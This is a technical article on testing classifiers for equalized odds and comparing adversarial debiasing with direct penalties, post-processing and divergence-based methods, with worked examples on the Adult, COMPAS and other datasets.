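Here 2N is 32,562, so G is about 259 without the adversary and 1.6 with it. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−G/2), which is below 10⁻⁵⁶ for the first model and 0.46 for the second. Even if the second model satisfied equalized odds exactly, the estimated information would average 2/32,562, or 0.00006 nats, so the measured 0.00005 is no larger than we would expect by chance.

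Zhang and colleagues tested the two rates separately and reported p-values of 0.25 for the false positive rates and 0.62 for the true positive rates. Recomputing them from the counts gives the same values, with z-scores of 1.15 and 0.49. The squares of these z-scores add up to 1.55, almost the same as G, so the two approaches use the same evidence.

The test works well because the table has only eight cells. In the supplement to their paper, Romano and colleagues note that standard tests of conditional independence for categorical data can detect violations in samples of realistic size only when there are very few categories. One test they cite, the Mantel-Haenszel test, adds up the differences between groups across labels before squaring the total, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. This makes it a poor choice for checking equalized odds.

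### Confidence intervals for every group and label

A high p-value does not mean the gaps are small, so the developer should report a confidence interval for each rate and each gap. Readers can then see how large a violation is consistent with the data.

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) treats equalized odds as two simultaneous tests and lowers the significance level of each from 0.05 to 0.025, a Bonferroni correction. The same correction applies to confidence intervals. If each gap has a 97.5% interval, both intervals contain the true gaps at least 95% of the time. The paper's tests are one-sided and can detect only a disadvantage to Black people. Differences in either direction violate equalized odds, so a full check needs two-sided tests.

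For the model trained with the adversary, the results are:

| | Women, 95% interval | Men, 95% interval | Men minus women, 97.5% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.8% to 7.2% | 6.4% to 7.6% | −0.5 to 1.6 points |
| True positive rate | 51.4% to 59.4% | 54.8% to 58.2% | −3.9 to 6.1 points |

The data are therefore compatible with a true positive rate that is six points higher for men. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 590 high-earning women. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would require a test set about 25 times as large, or about 400,000 people.

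These intervals account only for the choice of test data. Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, and a run from a different random start could produce different gaps. A developer should repeat the training several times and report the range of gaps.

When a combination of group and label has few people, the usual formulas for intervals and p-values become unreliable, and a permutation test is safer. It shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data have a gap at least as large as the real one. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) show that a careless shuffle can reject a fair classifier too often. They simulated two groups of 200 people, with positive labels for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time in both. A test at the 5% level should reject this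 fair classifier 5% of the time, but the ordinary permutation test rejected it 12% of the time.

This happens because the real groups have about 160 and 40 people with positive labels, while the shuffled groups have about 100 each. A false negative rate based on 40 people is noisy, so by chance alone the real gap has a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the shuffled gaps. An ordinary real gap therefore looks unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

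DiCiccio and colleagues offer two remedies. One divides each gap by its estimated standard error, which brought the rejection rate to 4.9%. The other shuffles people with positive labels separately from people with negative labels, so each group keeps its actual number of positive and negative labels. The second is the natural choice for equalized odds, which also compares people with the same label. A simple bootstrap, which resamples people within each group, rejected the fair classifier 10.8% of the time.

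### Other thresholds

The Adult counts describe decisions at one threshold, so they don't show whether the scores satisfy equalized odds. DiCiccio and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 for an ordinary logistic regression on the Adult data. The gaps between men and women were zero at both ends, where everyone gets the same decision, and varied in between.

If several thresholds are plausible, the developer should repeat the table of rates for each and divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five thresholds and two rates, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for each test. A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test within each label covers all thresholds at once, because its statistic is the largest gap in rates at any threshold.

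The G test also works on scores. The developer can divide the scores into ten ranges with similar numbers of people, then count the people in each range by group and label. This raises the degrees of freedom to 2 × 1 × 9 = 18. For a test set as large as Adult's, the estimated information would average 18/32,562, or 0.00055 nats, under exact equalized odds. That is eleven times the value measured for the adversary-trained model's decisions, so estimates from ten score ranges aren't comparable with estimates from two decisions.

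### Why the training adversary's loss is poor evidence

The training adversary's final loss gives an estimate of the violation, but it is not a reliable check because the predictor was trained to increase that particular adversary's loss. The predictor may only have moved the group information to where that adversary does not detect it.

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to classify tweets, for instance by sentiment, while an adversary tried to infer the writer's race, gender or age from a hidden layer. The data were balanced, so random guessing was right 50% of the time. After training, they froze each network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the same hidden layer.

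In the test on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across four combinations of task and attribute, attackers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed near 50%. Without adversarial training, attackers scored between 59.4% and 71.5%, so the training did remove some information.

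Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger fairness weights and several adversaries at once, but no setting removed all the information about the protected attribute. Five adversaries together reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. On held-out tweets by new authors from the original collection, the attackers still beat chance, with accuracies of 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. But on tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts from other sources, six of the same attackers' eight results were indistinguishable from guessing. The attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such leakage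 need not bias decisions about new people, and that attackers need to be tested on new samples.

They did not repeat the experiments on race, where the original leakage was largest. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used the same corpus of tweets with a newer language model, BERT. They compared several methods, including an adversarial one, for removing race from its hidden layers. In their tests on a fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left attackers 12 points above chance on one task and 13 on another. Their own method, which penalises a direct measure of statistical dependence, reduced attackers to chance.

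Both sides of this dispute support training a new attacker and evaluating it on new data. The amount of leakage found in a hidden layer does not apply to an adversary that reads only the score, because a score can hold far less information about group membership. The predictor can still adapt to the one adversary it was trained against, especially if that adversary was as limited as the one Zhang and colleagues used for the Adult data.

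### Training a new adversary

The check has four steps:

1. Run the frozen classifier on held-out people and record each person's score, true label and group.
2. Split these records into two halves. If the data contain several records for one person, keep them in the same half.
3. On the first half, train a new model from random starting weights to predict the group from the score and the label. It should be more flexible than the training adversary, such as a network with two hidden layers or a set of decision trees.
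4. On the second half, subtract the new adversary's average loss from that of a baseline that always predicts each group's share among people with the same label.

The baseline's loss estimates H(Z|Y), so the difference estimates a lower bound on I(Z;Ŷ|Y), by the identity that Roh and colleagues proved. The developer can calculate the difference in loss for each person and use the spread to estimate a standard error. For the Adult decisions made without an adversary, half the test set would give a difference of about 0.0080 nats with a standard error of 0.0013, which is clear evidence of a violation. A negative difference means that the new adversary has overfitted the first half and needs simplifying, so it isn't evidence of fairness.

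The developer should also run the procedure on an ordinary classifier with known gaps in error rates, to confirm that the new adversary can detect those gaps.

Another way to measure the result is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the adversary gives a randomly chosen man a higher probability of being male than a randomly chosen woman. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that if a set of inputs is independent of a group label, every classifier that uses those inputs has an AUC of one half. Any test of whether the AUC equals one half is therefore a test of independence, even when the groups differ in size. The paper recommends the Brunner-Munzel test, among others.

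To check equalized odds, the developer must calculate the AUC separately within each label. On the Adult test set, knowing only whether a person is a high earner is enough to predict sex with an AUC of 0.595. An overall AUC of 0.595 would therefore not indicate a violation, and a lower one would not rule one out.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a case in which an overall check misses a large leak. They took numerical summaries of chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung, and tried to remove the information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts them with an AUC of 0.886. Afterward, an attacker given only the summaries could predict tubes with an AUC of 0.804. This was lower than the AUC from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the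 summaries revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771.

The same study shows why the attacker has to be flexible. The removal method, LEACE, eliminates only linear traces of an attribute. In tests on face photographs, linear attackers averaged AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55 on new data, while neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. He and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each label, because the attacker can do well on one label even when the average is low.

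### The fair dummies test

Romano and colleagues developed a test that gives a p-value for equalized odds even when scores, labels or groups are continuous. It uses the resampled attribute Z̃, which they call a "fair dummy", and works for any classifier, however the developer trained it:

1. Split the held-out data into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a model r(Z,Y) that predicts the score Ŷ from the group and the true label.
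3. On the second part, calculate the average squared error t\* of these predictions.
4. Replace every Z in the second part with a fair dummy and calculate the error again. Repeat this K times to get t₁, …, t_K.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of dummy errors that are no larger than t\*) / (K + 1).

If the scores depend on the group among people with the same label, the real groups predict the scores better than the dummies do, so t\* is unusually small. The inequality in the last step is reversed in the preprint, which would give clear violations p-values near one.

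In the Adult example, a decision is 1 if the classifier predicts high income and 0 otherwise. Without the adversary, r(Z,Y) is approximately the rate of high-income predictions for each sex and label, such as 0.025 for low-earning women. The average squared error is about 0.1015 with the real sexes and 0.1035 with dummies. On half the test set, the dummy errors have a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so the real error is about nine standard deviations below their average. With 999 dummies, the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest possible. With the adversary, the real error and the dummy average differ by about 0.00002, less than one standard deviation.

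The p-value is valid under these conditions:

- The people in the test data are independent draws from the same population.
- The classifier was fixed before the developer looked at the test data.
- The model r was fitted on the other part of the data.
- The dummies come from the true distribution of Z given Y, and their selection ignores the scores.

Under these conditions, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any choice of r and any measure of error. A poor choice only makes violations harder to detect.

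The last condition is the hardest to meet, because developers usually have to estimate the distribution of Z given Y. With a yes-or-no label, they can avoid the estimate by shuffling people's real group memberships among those with the same label, as in the second remedy of DiCiccio and colleagues. With a continuous label, an inaccurate estimate can make a fair classifier fail the check.

The standard version can also detect only differences in average scores. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, r(Z,Y) can take only four values, and squared error makes each one the average score for that group and label. The test therefore has no power in the earlier example, where one group's scores are all 0.5 and the other's are split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, because both groups average 0.5.

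A developer can remove this blind spot by replacing the squared error with the loss of the new adversary from the previous check. The developer trains the adversary on the first part of the data, then calculates its average loss on the second part with the real groups and with each set of dummies. The p-value formula stays the same. The test detects any difference in the scores that the adversary learned to use, and the p-value remains valid even if the adversary is weak or badly calibrated.

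Romano and colleagues applied the standard test to models trained with other researchers' methods. One task was to rank 12,958 nursery school applications in four classes, with the family's financial standing as the protected attribute. Over 20 random splits of the data, the p-values for an adversarially debiased neural network were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for a fair model. A linear model trained in the same way appeared to violate equalized odds. For multi-class or numerical predictions, they knew of no way to certify that a model satisfies equalized odds exactly or to bound the violation precisely, so a high p-value in these cases means only that this test found no violation.

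## How adversarial debiasing compares with other methods in experiments

A classifier can pass all these checks and still be less accurate than one produced by a simpler method. Some alternatives to adversarial debiasing adjust the decisions after training. Others keep a fairness penalty but use a different divergence, or calculate the penalty from the data without a second model. In the most useful recent comparison, Xu tested three adversarial methods and a direct estimate of I(Z;Ŷ|Y) on the same datasets with the same predictor network.

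### Estimating the information directly

To calculate Xu's penalty for a batch of training examples, the program does the following:

1. Sort the people by true label and group.
2. Average the predicted probabilities within each combination of label and group.
3. For each combination, calculate the KL divergence of that average from the average for everyone with the same label.
4. Average these divergences, weighting each combination by its share of the batch.

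There is no second model to train, so the penalty can't lag behind the predictor. But it can miss information about the group that an adversary could detect. The calculation treats a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a yes, so with a yes-or-no label it depends only on each group's average score. In the earlier example where one group's repayers all score 0.5 and the other's score 0.2 or 0.8, the penalty is zero. For the lender's original model with its two scores, the penalty is 0.004 nats, although the scores contain 0.026 nats of information about the group.

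Chance differences between the groups also inflate the estimate, as they do in the G test. With yes-or-no decisions, two labels and two groups, they add about 0.002 nats on average in a batch of 512. A weak adversary lowers the estimate.

Xu also divides the prediction loss and the penalty by the sizes of their gradients, so that neither dominates the update. In a test on occupation data, removing this normalization produced a much narrower range of trade-offs and a lower AUC. The formulas for the adversarial baselines do not include it, so part of the direct method's advantage may come from the normalization rather than the absence of an adversary.

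### A side-by-side test on five datasets

| Dataset | People | Label | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Reoffending within two years | Race, two groups |
| Bank | 45,211 | Subscribing to a term deposit | Marital status, two groups |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Smiling in a photograph | Gender |
| ACSOccupation | 2,576 | Occupation, 20 classes | Race, nine groups |

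Every neural method used a network with two hidden layers, and Xu averaged the results over five divisions of the data into training and test sets. The adversarial baselines differ from the published methods they represent:

- The baseline called "Adversarial" cites Madras and colleagues, whose adversary received a hidden layer and the true label. This version receives only the hidden layer, so it targets demographic parity.
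- The FR-Train baseline gives its adversary the predicted probabilities and the true label. It is therefore a fair test of the standard adversary for equalized odds, although it omits FR-Train's defence against altered data.
- The Fair Dummies baseline uses the resampled attribute of Romano and colleagues. But it subtracts the adversary's loss instead of swapping the answers, and it has no covariance penalty. Some of its selected fairness weights are above 100 million, which suggests that the adversary's gradient was almost zero.

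The next table gives each method's highest average AUC with an error-rate gap of at most two percentage points. The gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates when each decision is drawn at random with the probability the model predicts.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation | 0.794 | 0.697 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| FR-Train | 0.511 | None | 0.909 | None |
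| Fair Dummies | 0.754 | 0.700 | 0.908 | None |
| Adversary without the label | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.901 | None |

"None" means that no trained version met the limit. Direct estimation was the only method in the table that produced a useful classifier on all four datasets. On Bank, the methods performed similarly at a limit of two points, but at a limit of one point direct estimation still had an AUC of 0.880, while the adversarial methods fell to between 0.51 and 0.62.

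On Adult, the direct penalty did almost no better than an ordinary network that did not receive gender, which had a gap of 1.2 points and an AUC of 0.793. A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. If the other features are independent of the group given the label, and every label can occur in every group, then no predictor that satisfies equalized odds can be more informative about the label than the best predictor that ignores the group. The small gap of the network without gender suggests that this independence condition nearly holds for the Adult features Xu used. The adversarial methods did worse than this network, which suggests that their training failed, not that fairness made the worse results unavoidable.

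Such failures can be hard to see from accuracy alone. On Bank, the adversary without the label reached 88.1% accuracy with a gap of only 0.06 points, while the direct method's best accuracy within the two-point limit was 86.5%. But about 88% of Bank clients did not subscribe, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone does equally well. On Adult, FR-Train's accuracy averaged 55% across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If two runs had predicted "yes" for nearly everyone and three had predicted "no" for nearly everyone, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same.

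### Results for thresholded decisions

Most deployed classifiers compare a score with a threshold instead of drawing decisions at random. Xu also reports results for thresholded decisions, where the direct method has a much smaller advantage. On Adult, with a limit of five points, its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary network without gender and 78.4% for FR-Train.

On CelebA, a reductions method, which repeatedly reweights the training examples and combines the resulting classifiers, had the best accuracy within five points, at 84.3%. Direct estimation reached 83.5%, and FR-Train and the adversary without the label both reached about 81%. With a limit of two points, the two adversarial methods reached about 66%. The only direct-estimation model that met this limit had an accuracy of 48% and an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

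One reason is that equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates at a threshold. Another may be that Xu chose thresholds to maximise accuracy minus λ times the gap on the training data. If this λ is each method's own fairness weight, as the notation suggests, it never exceeded 1 for the direct method but reached 100 million in some adversarial runs. Xu's choice of thresholds would then have put much more weight on fairness for the adversarial methods.

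Xu instead concludes from the CelebA results that thresholding can hide group differences that remain in the scores. The scores are therefore worth examining if other people will use them or if the threshold may change. For a classifier with one fixed threshold, the thresholded results are the relevant ones.

On the occupation data, the direct method and FR-Train performed almost equally well. Their average AUCs over the 20 occupations were 0.600 ± 0.018 and 0.590 ± 0.008 when the estimated I(Z;Ŷ|Y) was at or below 0.005 nats. The adversary that did not receive the label reached an AUC of 0.526. Xu then kept records with missing values, repeated the experiment on 575,989 people, and described FR-Train as a strong baseline there too. An adversary that receives the right inputs can therefore be competitive, particularly when it has plenty of data.

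### Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing changes a trained classifier's decisions without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues' version for yes-or-no decisions uses two probabilities for each group, the chance of approving a person whom the classifier approved and the chance of approving a person whom it refused. A linear program finds the probabilities that equalize error rates across groups with the lowest expected loss.

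The lender's original decisions have a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, and false positive rates of 20% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. To minimise the total number of errors, post-processing leaves group 1 unchanged. In group 0 it approves a random 90% of the people whom the classifier approved and a random 40% of those whom it refused:

true positive rate = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

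false positive rate = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

The error rates now match, but only because the lender makes worse decisions about group 0. Accuracy falls from 68% to 62%, barely above the 60% the lender would get by refusing everyone. Post-processing can't refuse only the defaulters in group 1, because the original decisions don't distinguish them from the repayers the lender also approved.

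The method has more options with scores, because it can choose a separate threshold for each group and randomize between thresholds where necessary. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the exact probability of a positive label given the features and the group, the score and the group alone are enough to make the best equalized odds decisions.

Without such a score, post-processing can be far from optimal, as Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017). Suppose that 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay their loans, and the groups are equally large. One feature matches the true outcome for 85% of both repayers and defaulters in each group. The most accurate decisions approve everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 0, and are right 90% of the time. Post-processing those decisions can equalize the error rates only by approving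 people at random, with 50% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalized odds with 85% accuracy. If the lender had kept accurate scores, separate thresholds for the two groups would recover this classifier.

Unlike post-processing, adversarial training can change which features the predictor uses, so it can in principle find a better classifier directly. Post-processing always requires a person's group membership, but it works on a model that the developer cannot retrain.

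### Post-processing in different settings

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, in fields including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data. The study has no adversarial baseline, but it shows how much the results of post-processing depend on the data.

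Under the equalized odds constraint, the gap in error rates fell in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation. It fell in 12 of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 percentage points, but in only three of the seven where it had started below 10 points. In agricultural lending, the gap for one model rose from 7.3 to 17.7 points. A constraint can make a nearly fair classifier less fair, which is a good reason for a developer to measure the original gap first.

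Some of the failures came from how Narla measured the gap or fitted the thresholds. The gap was the difference between the most and least favoured groups, with no minimum group size. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's original gap was 100 points with these groups included and 29.6 points without them.

Random forests fitted their training data almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those data worked badly on new people. In a test on student grades under the demographic parity constraint, the gap in selection rates rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points when the thresholds were chosen on the training data, but fell to 0.7 points when they were chosen on held-out data.

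Fairness accounts for only part of the accuracy lost in the study. Some of the loss arose because the original models used the default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative labels equal weight. For example, one model for consumer loans began predicting default for about 40% of borrowers, twice the actual default rate.

### Other divergences in the min-max game

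The Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to a large family called f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ q(s) f(p(s)/q(s)).

Zhong and Tandon train a second network to estimate three other members of this family: KL divergence, the squared Hellinger distance and the χ² divergence. They use the identity

D_f(P‖Q) = max over T of E_P[T(s)] − E_Q[f\*(T(s))],

where f\*(t) is the largest value of xt − f(x) over x. The function T plays the part of the adversary. Setting T = log D and f\*(t) = −log(1 − eᵗ) gives the objective of the two-sample adversary described earlier.

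For the χ² divergence, f(x) = (x − 1)² and f\*(t) = t + t²/4. One score s contributes p(s)T − q(s)(T + T²/4), which is largest when T = 2(p(s)/q(s) − 1). Substituting this value gives q(s)(p(s)/q(s) − 1)², which matches the term for s in the definition of the divergence.

All these divergences are zero in the same cases but differ in size elsewhere. For the lender's defaulters, with approval rates of 20% and 50%, the χ² divergence of group 0 from group 1 is 0.360, the KL divergence is 0.193, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.103 and the equally weighted JSD is 0.051. The same λ therefore has a different effect with each divergence. The χ² divergence, like the KL divergence, can be infinite.

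Zhong and Tandon compare methods by plotting accuracy against the fairness gap for many values of λ and calculating the area under the curve. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, their method scored 0.85 for equalized odds over the full range, against 0.84 for the best rival. In the region where the gap is no larger than an ordinary classifier's, their method scored 0.904, against 0.820 for the best rival and 0.733 for the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues. On COMPAS and the law school data, its lead over the best rival in this region was less than 0.01.

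These results are weak evidence that the choice of divergence matters. The ordinary classifier's total gap on Adult was only 1.65 percentage points, so the largest gain occurred where there was little unfairness to remove. An average accuracy of 0.904 would also be higher than the 84.3% the same network achieved without a fairness penalty, which is hard to explain. For each dataset, Zhong and Tandon report the best of their three divergences, which favours their method. They do not compare it with adversarial debiasing.

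### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, avoid a second network by comparing people's scores in pairs. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two score distributions p and q is

D_CS = −log [(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)].

To estimate it, the program calculates the similarity of two scores s and t as exp(−(s − t)²/(2σ²)), where σ is a bandwidth that the developer chooses. It then averages the similarity over pairs within group 0, pairs within group 1 and pairs with one person from each group. If these averages are A₀₀, A₁₁ and A₀₁, the estimate is

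log A₀₀ + log A₁₁ − 2 log A₀₁.

The estimate is zero if the two groups have identical sets of scores. Unlike Xu's estimate, it can detect a difference between groups that have the same average score but different distributions. As published, it compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, so it targets demographic parity. A developer who wants equalized odds would have to calculate it separately within each label.

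Liu and colleagues argue that the method benefits from a tighter bound, because D_CS between two normal distributions is never larger than their KL divergence. Their proof covers only half of the divergence as they define it, and the inequality can fail for the full divergence. For example, if p has mean 0 and variance 0.5, and q has mean 2 and variance 1, D_CS is 2.73 and KL(p‖q) is 2.10. Even if the inequality held, a smaller penalty would not be an advantage in itself, since the developer can multiply any penalty by a larger λ.

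Their experiments on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, gave these results in percentages and percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the difference in average scores | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
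| Penalty on I(Z;Ŷ) | 81.81 ± 0.52 | 0.71 ± 0.40 | 12.45 ± 2.38 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.04 ± 0.51 | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |
| Post-processing (Hardt and colleagues) | 80.25 ± 0.83 | 5.75 ± 1.67 | 2.12 ± 1.44 |

The last column, labeled "EO", measures equal opportunity, not equalized odds. Liu and colleagues describe adversarial methods as predicting the group from a learned representation, and they do not say that their adversary received the true label, so they probably trained it for demographic parity. Even so, it left the demographic parity gap almost unchanged and reduced accuracy by four points. Because the experiment compares a working penalty with an adversary whose training failed, it provides little evidence about what a well-trained adversary for equalized odds could achieve.

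The Cauchy-Schwarz result does not show equalized odds either, because the table omits false positive rates. About 11% of women and 30% of men in the Adult test set are high earners. A classifier that selected 20% of each group, with a true positive rate of 55% in both, would have a false positive rate of 16% for women and 5% for men.

Tuning was still necessary without the adversary. Liu and colleagues varied the bandwidth while keeping the fairness weight fixed. Bandwidths of 0.5 and 1 gave small fairness gaps but only 25% accuracy. Bandwidths from 5 to 20 gave accuracy above 82%, but the demographic parity gap was between 16 and 22 points, similar to or larger than the gap with no penalty.

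### Why the results disagree

The adversary's inputs explain part of the disagreement. In Xu's comparison, the adversary that received the label Y did better on the occupation data, and slightly better on Bank, than the one that received only a hidden layer. When a study reports that "adversarial debiasing" performs badly on equalized odds, it helps to check first whether the adversary had access to Y.

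The studies also use different measures of unfairness. The lender's original decisions have equal true positive rates and a 30-point difference in false positive rates. Xu's measure averages the two differences, which would give 15 points. Zhong and Tandon add them, which would give 30, and the measure Liu and colleagues use would give zero. The same decisions can therefore look fair in one paper and unfair in another.

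Tuning is harder to judge but may matter more. Liu and colleagues tried 15 weights for their penalty, from one millionth to 150, and 10 weights for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5. In Xu's results for Adult, the selected FR-Train weights are powers of √10 (about 3.2), while the direct method's weights are multiples of 0.1. FR-Train had a thresholded accuracy of 78.4% at a weight of 0.32, but its predictions were close to useless at 3.2. A finer search between these values might have found a good compromise. Neither paper describes starting the adversary with a trained predictor or increasing λ gradually, though both steps can help prevent collapse.

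The smaller occupation dataset has 180 combinations of label and group. Each combination has about 14 people on average, with about three in each test set, which is too few for differences of 0.01 in AUC to mean much.

Older experiments do not establish how adversarial debiasing ranks against other methods. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with ordinary training. The results described earlier from Pfohl and colleagues depended on the threshold, and those from Romano and colleagues depended on the type of predictor.

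### When an adversary is still useful

For a yes-or-no label, a few large groups and a fixed threshold, these experiments give little reason to start with an adversary. Post-processing is the easiest option if the developer has good scores and may use group membership when making decisions. Otherwise, a direct penalty is easier to train than an adversary. The developer should still compare the error rates at the chosen threshold, since the penalty controls only average scores.

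An adversary has a clearer advantage when the label or the protected attribute is continuous. Xu's estimate needs several people with each combination of values, which is impossible if everyone has a different age or income. The developer could group ages into bands, but this ignores differences within each band and leaves fewer people for each comparison. An adversary can learn a smooth relation from all the data, for example by comparing real attributes with resampled or shuffled ones. Xu accepts that such cases often require adversarial or other learned estimators.

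The same applies to outputs with many dimensions, such as a generated image or a representation that other people will use. Averaging such outputs within each group would miss most differences between the groups, while a neural network can use patterns across all the dimensions. Pairwise penalties like Cauchy-Schwarz also work here, but they depend on a choice of similarity measure, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

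A protected attribute with several categories does not by itself justify using an adversary, since the direct method handled nine racial groups and 20 occupations at least as well as FR-Train did. The adversary's advantage for continuous attributes and complex outputs is inferred mainly from how the methods work, not from experiments, because Xu tested only categorical attributes and used the direct estimate only for them.
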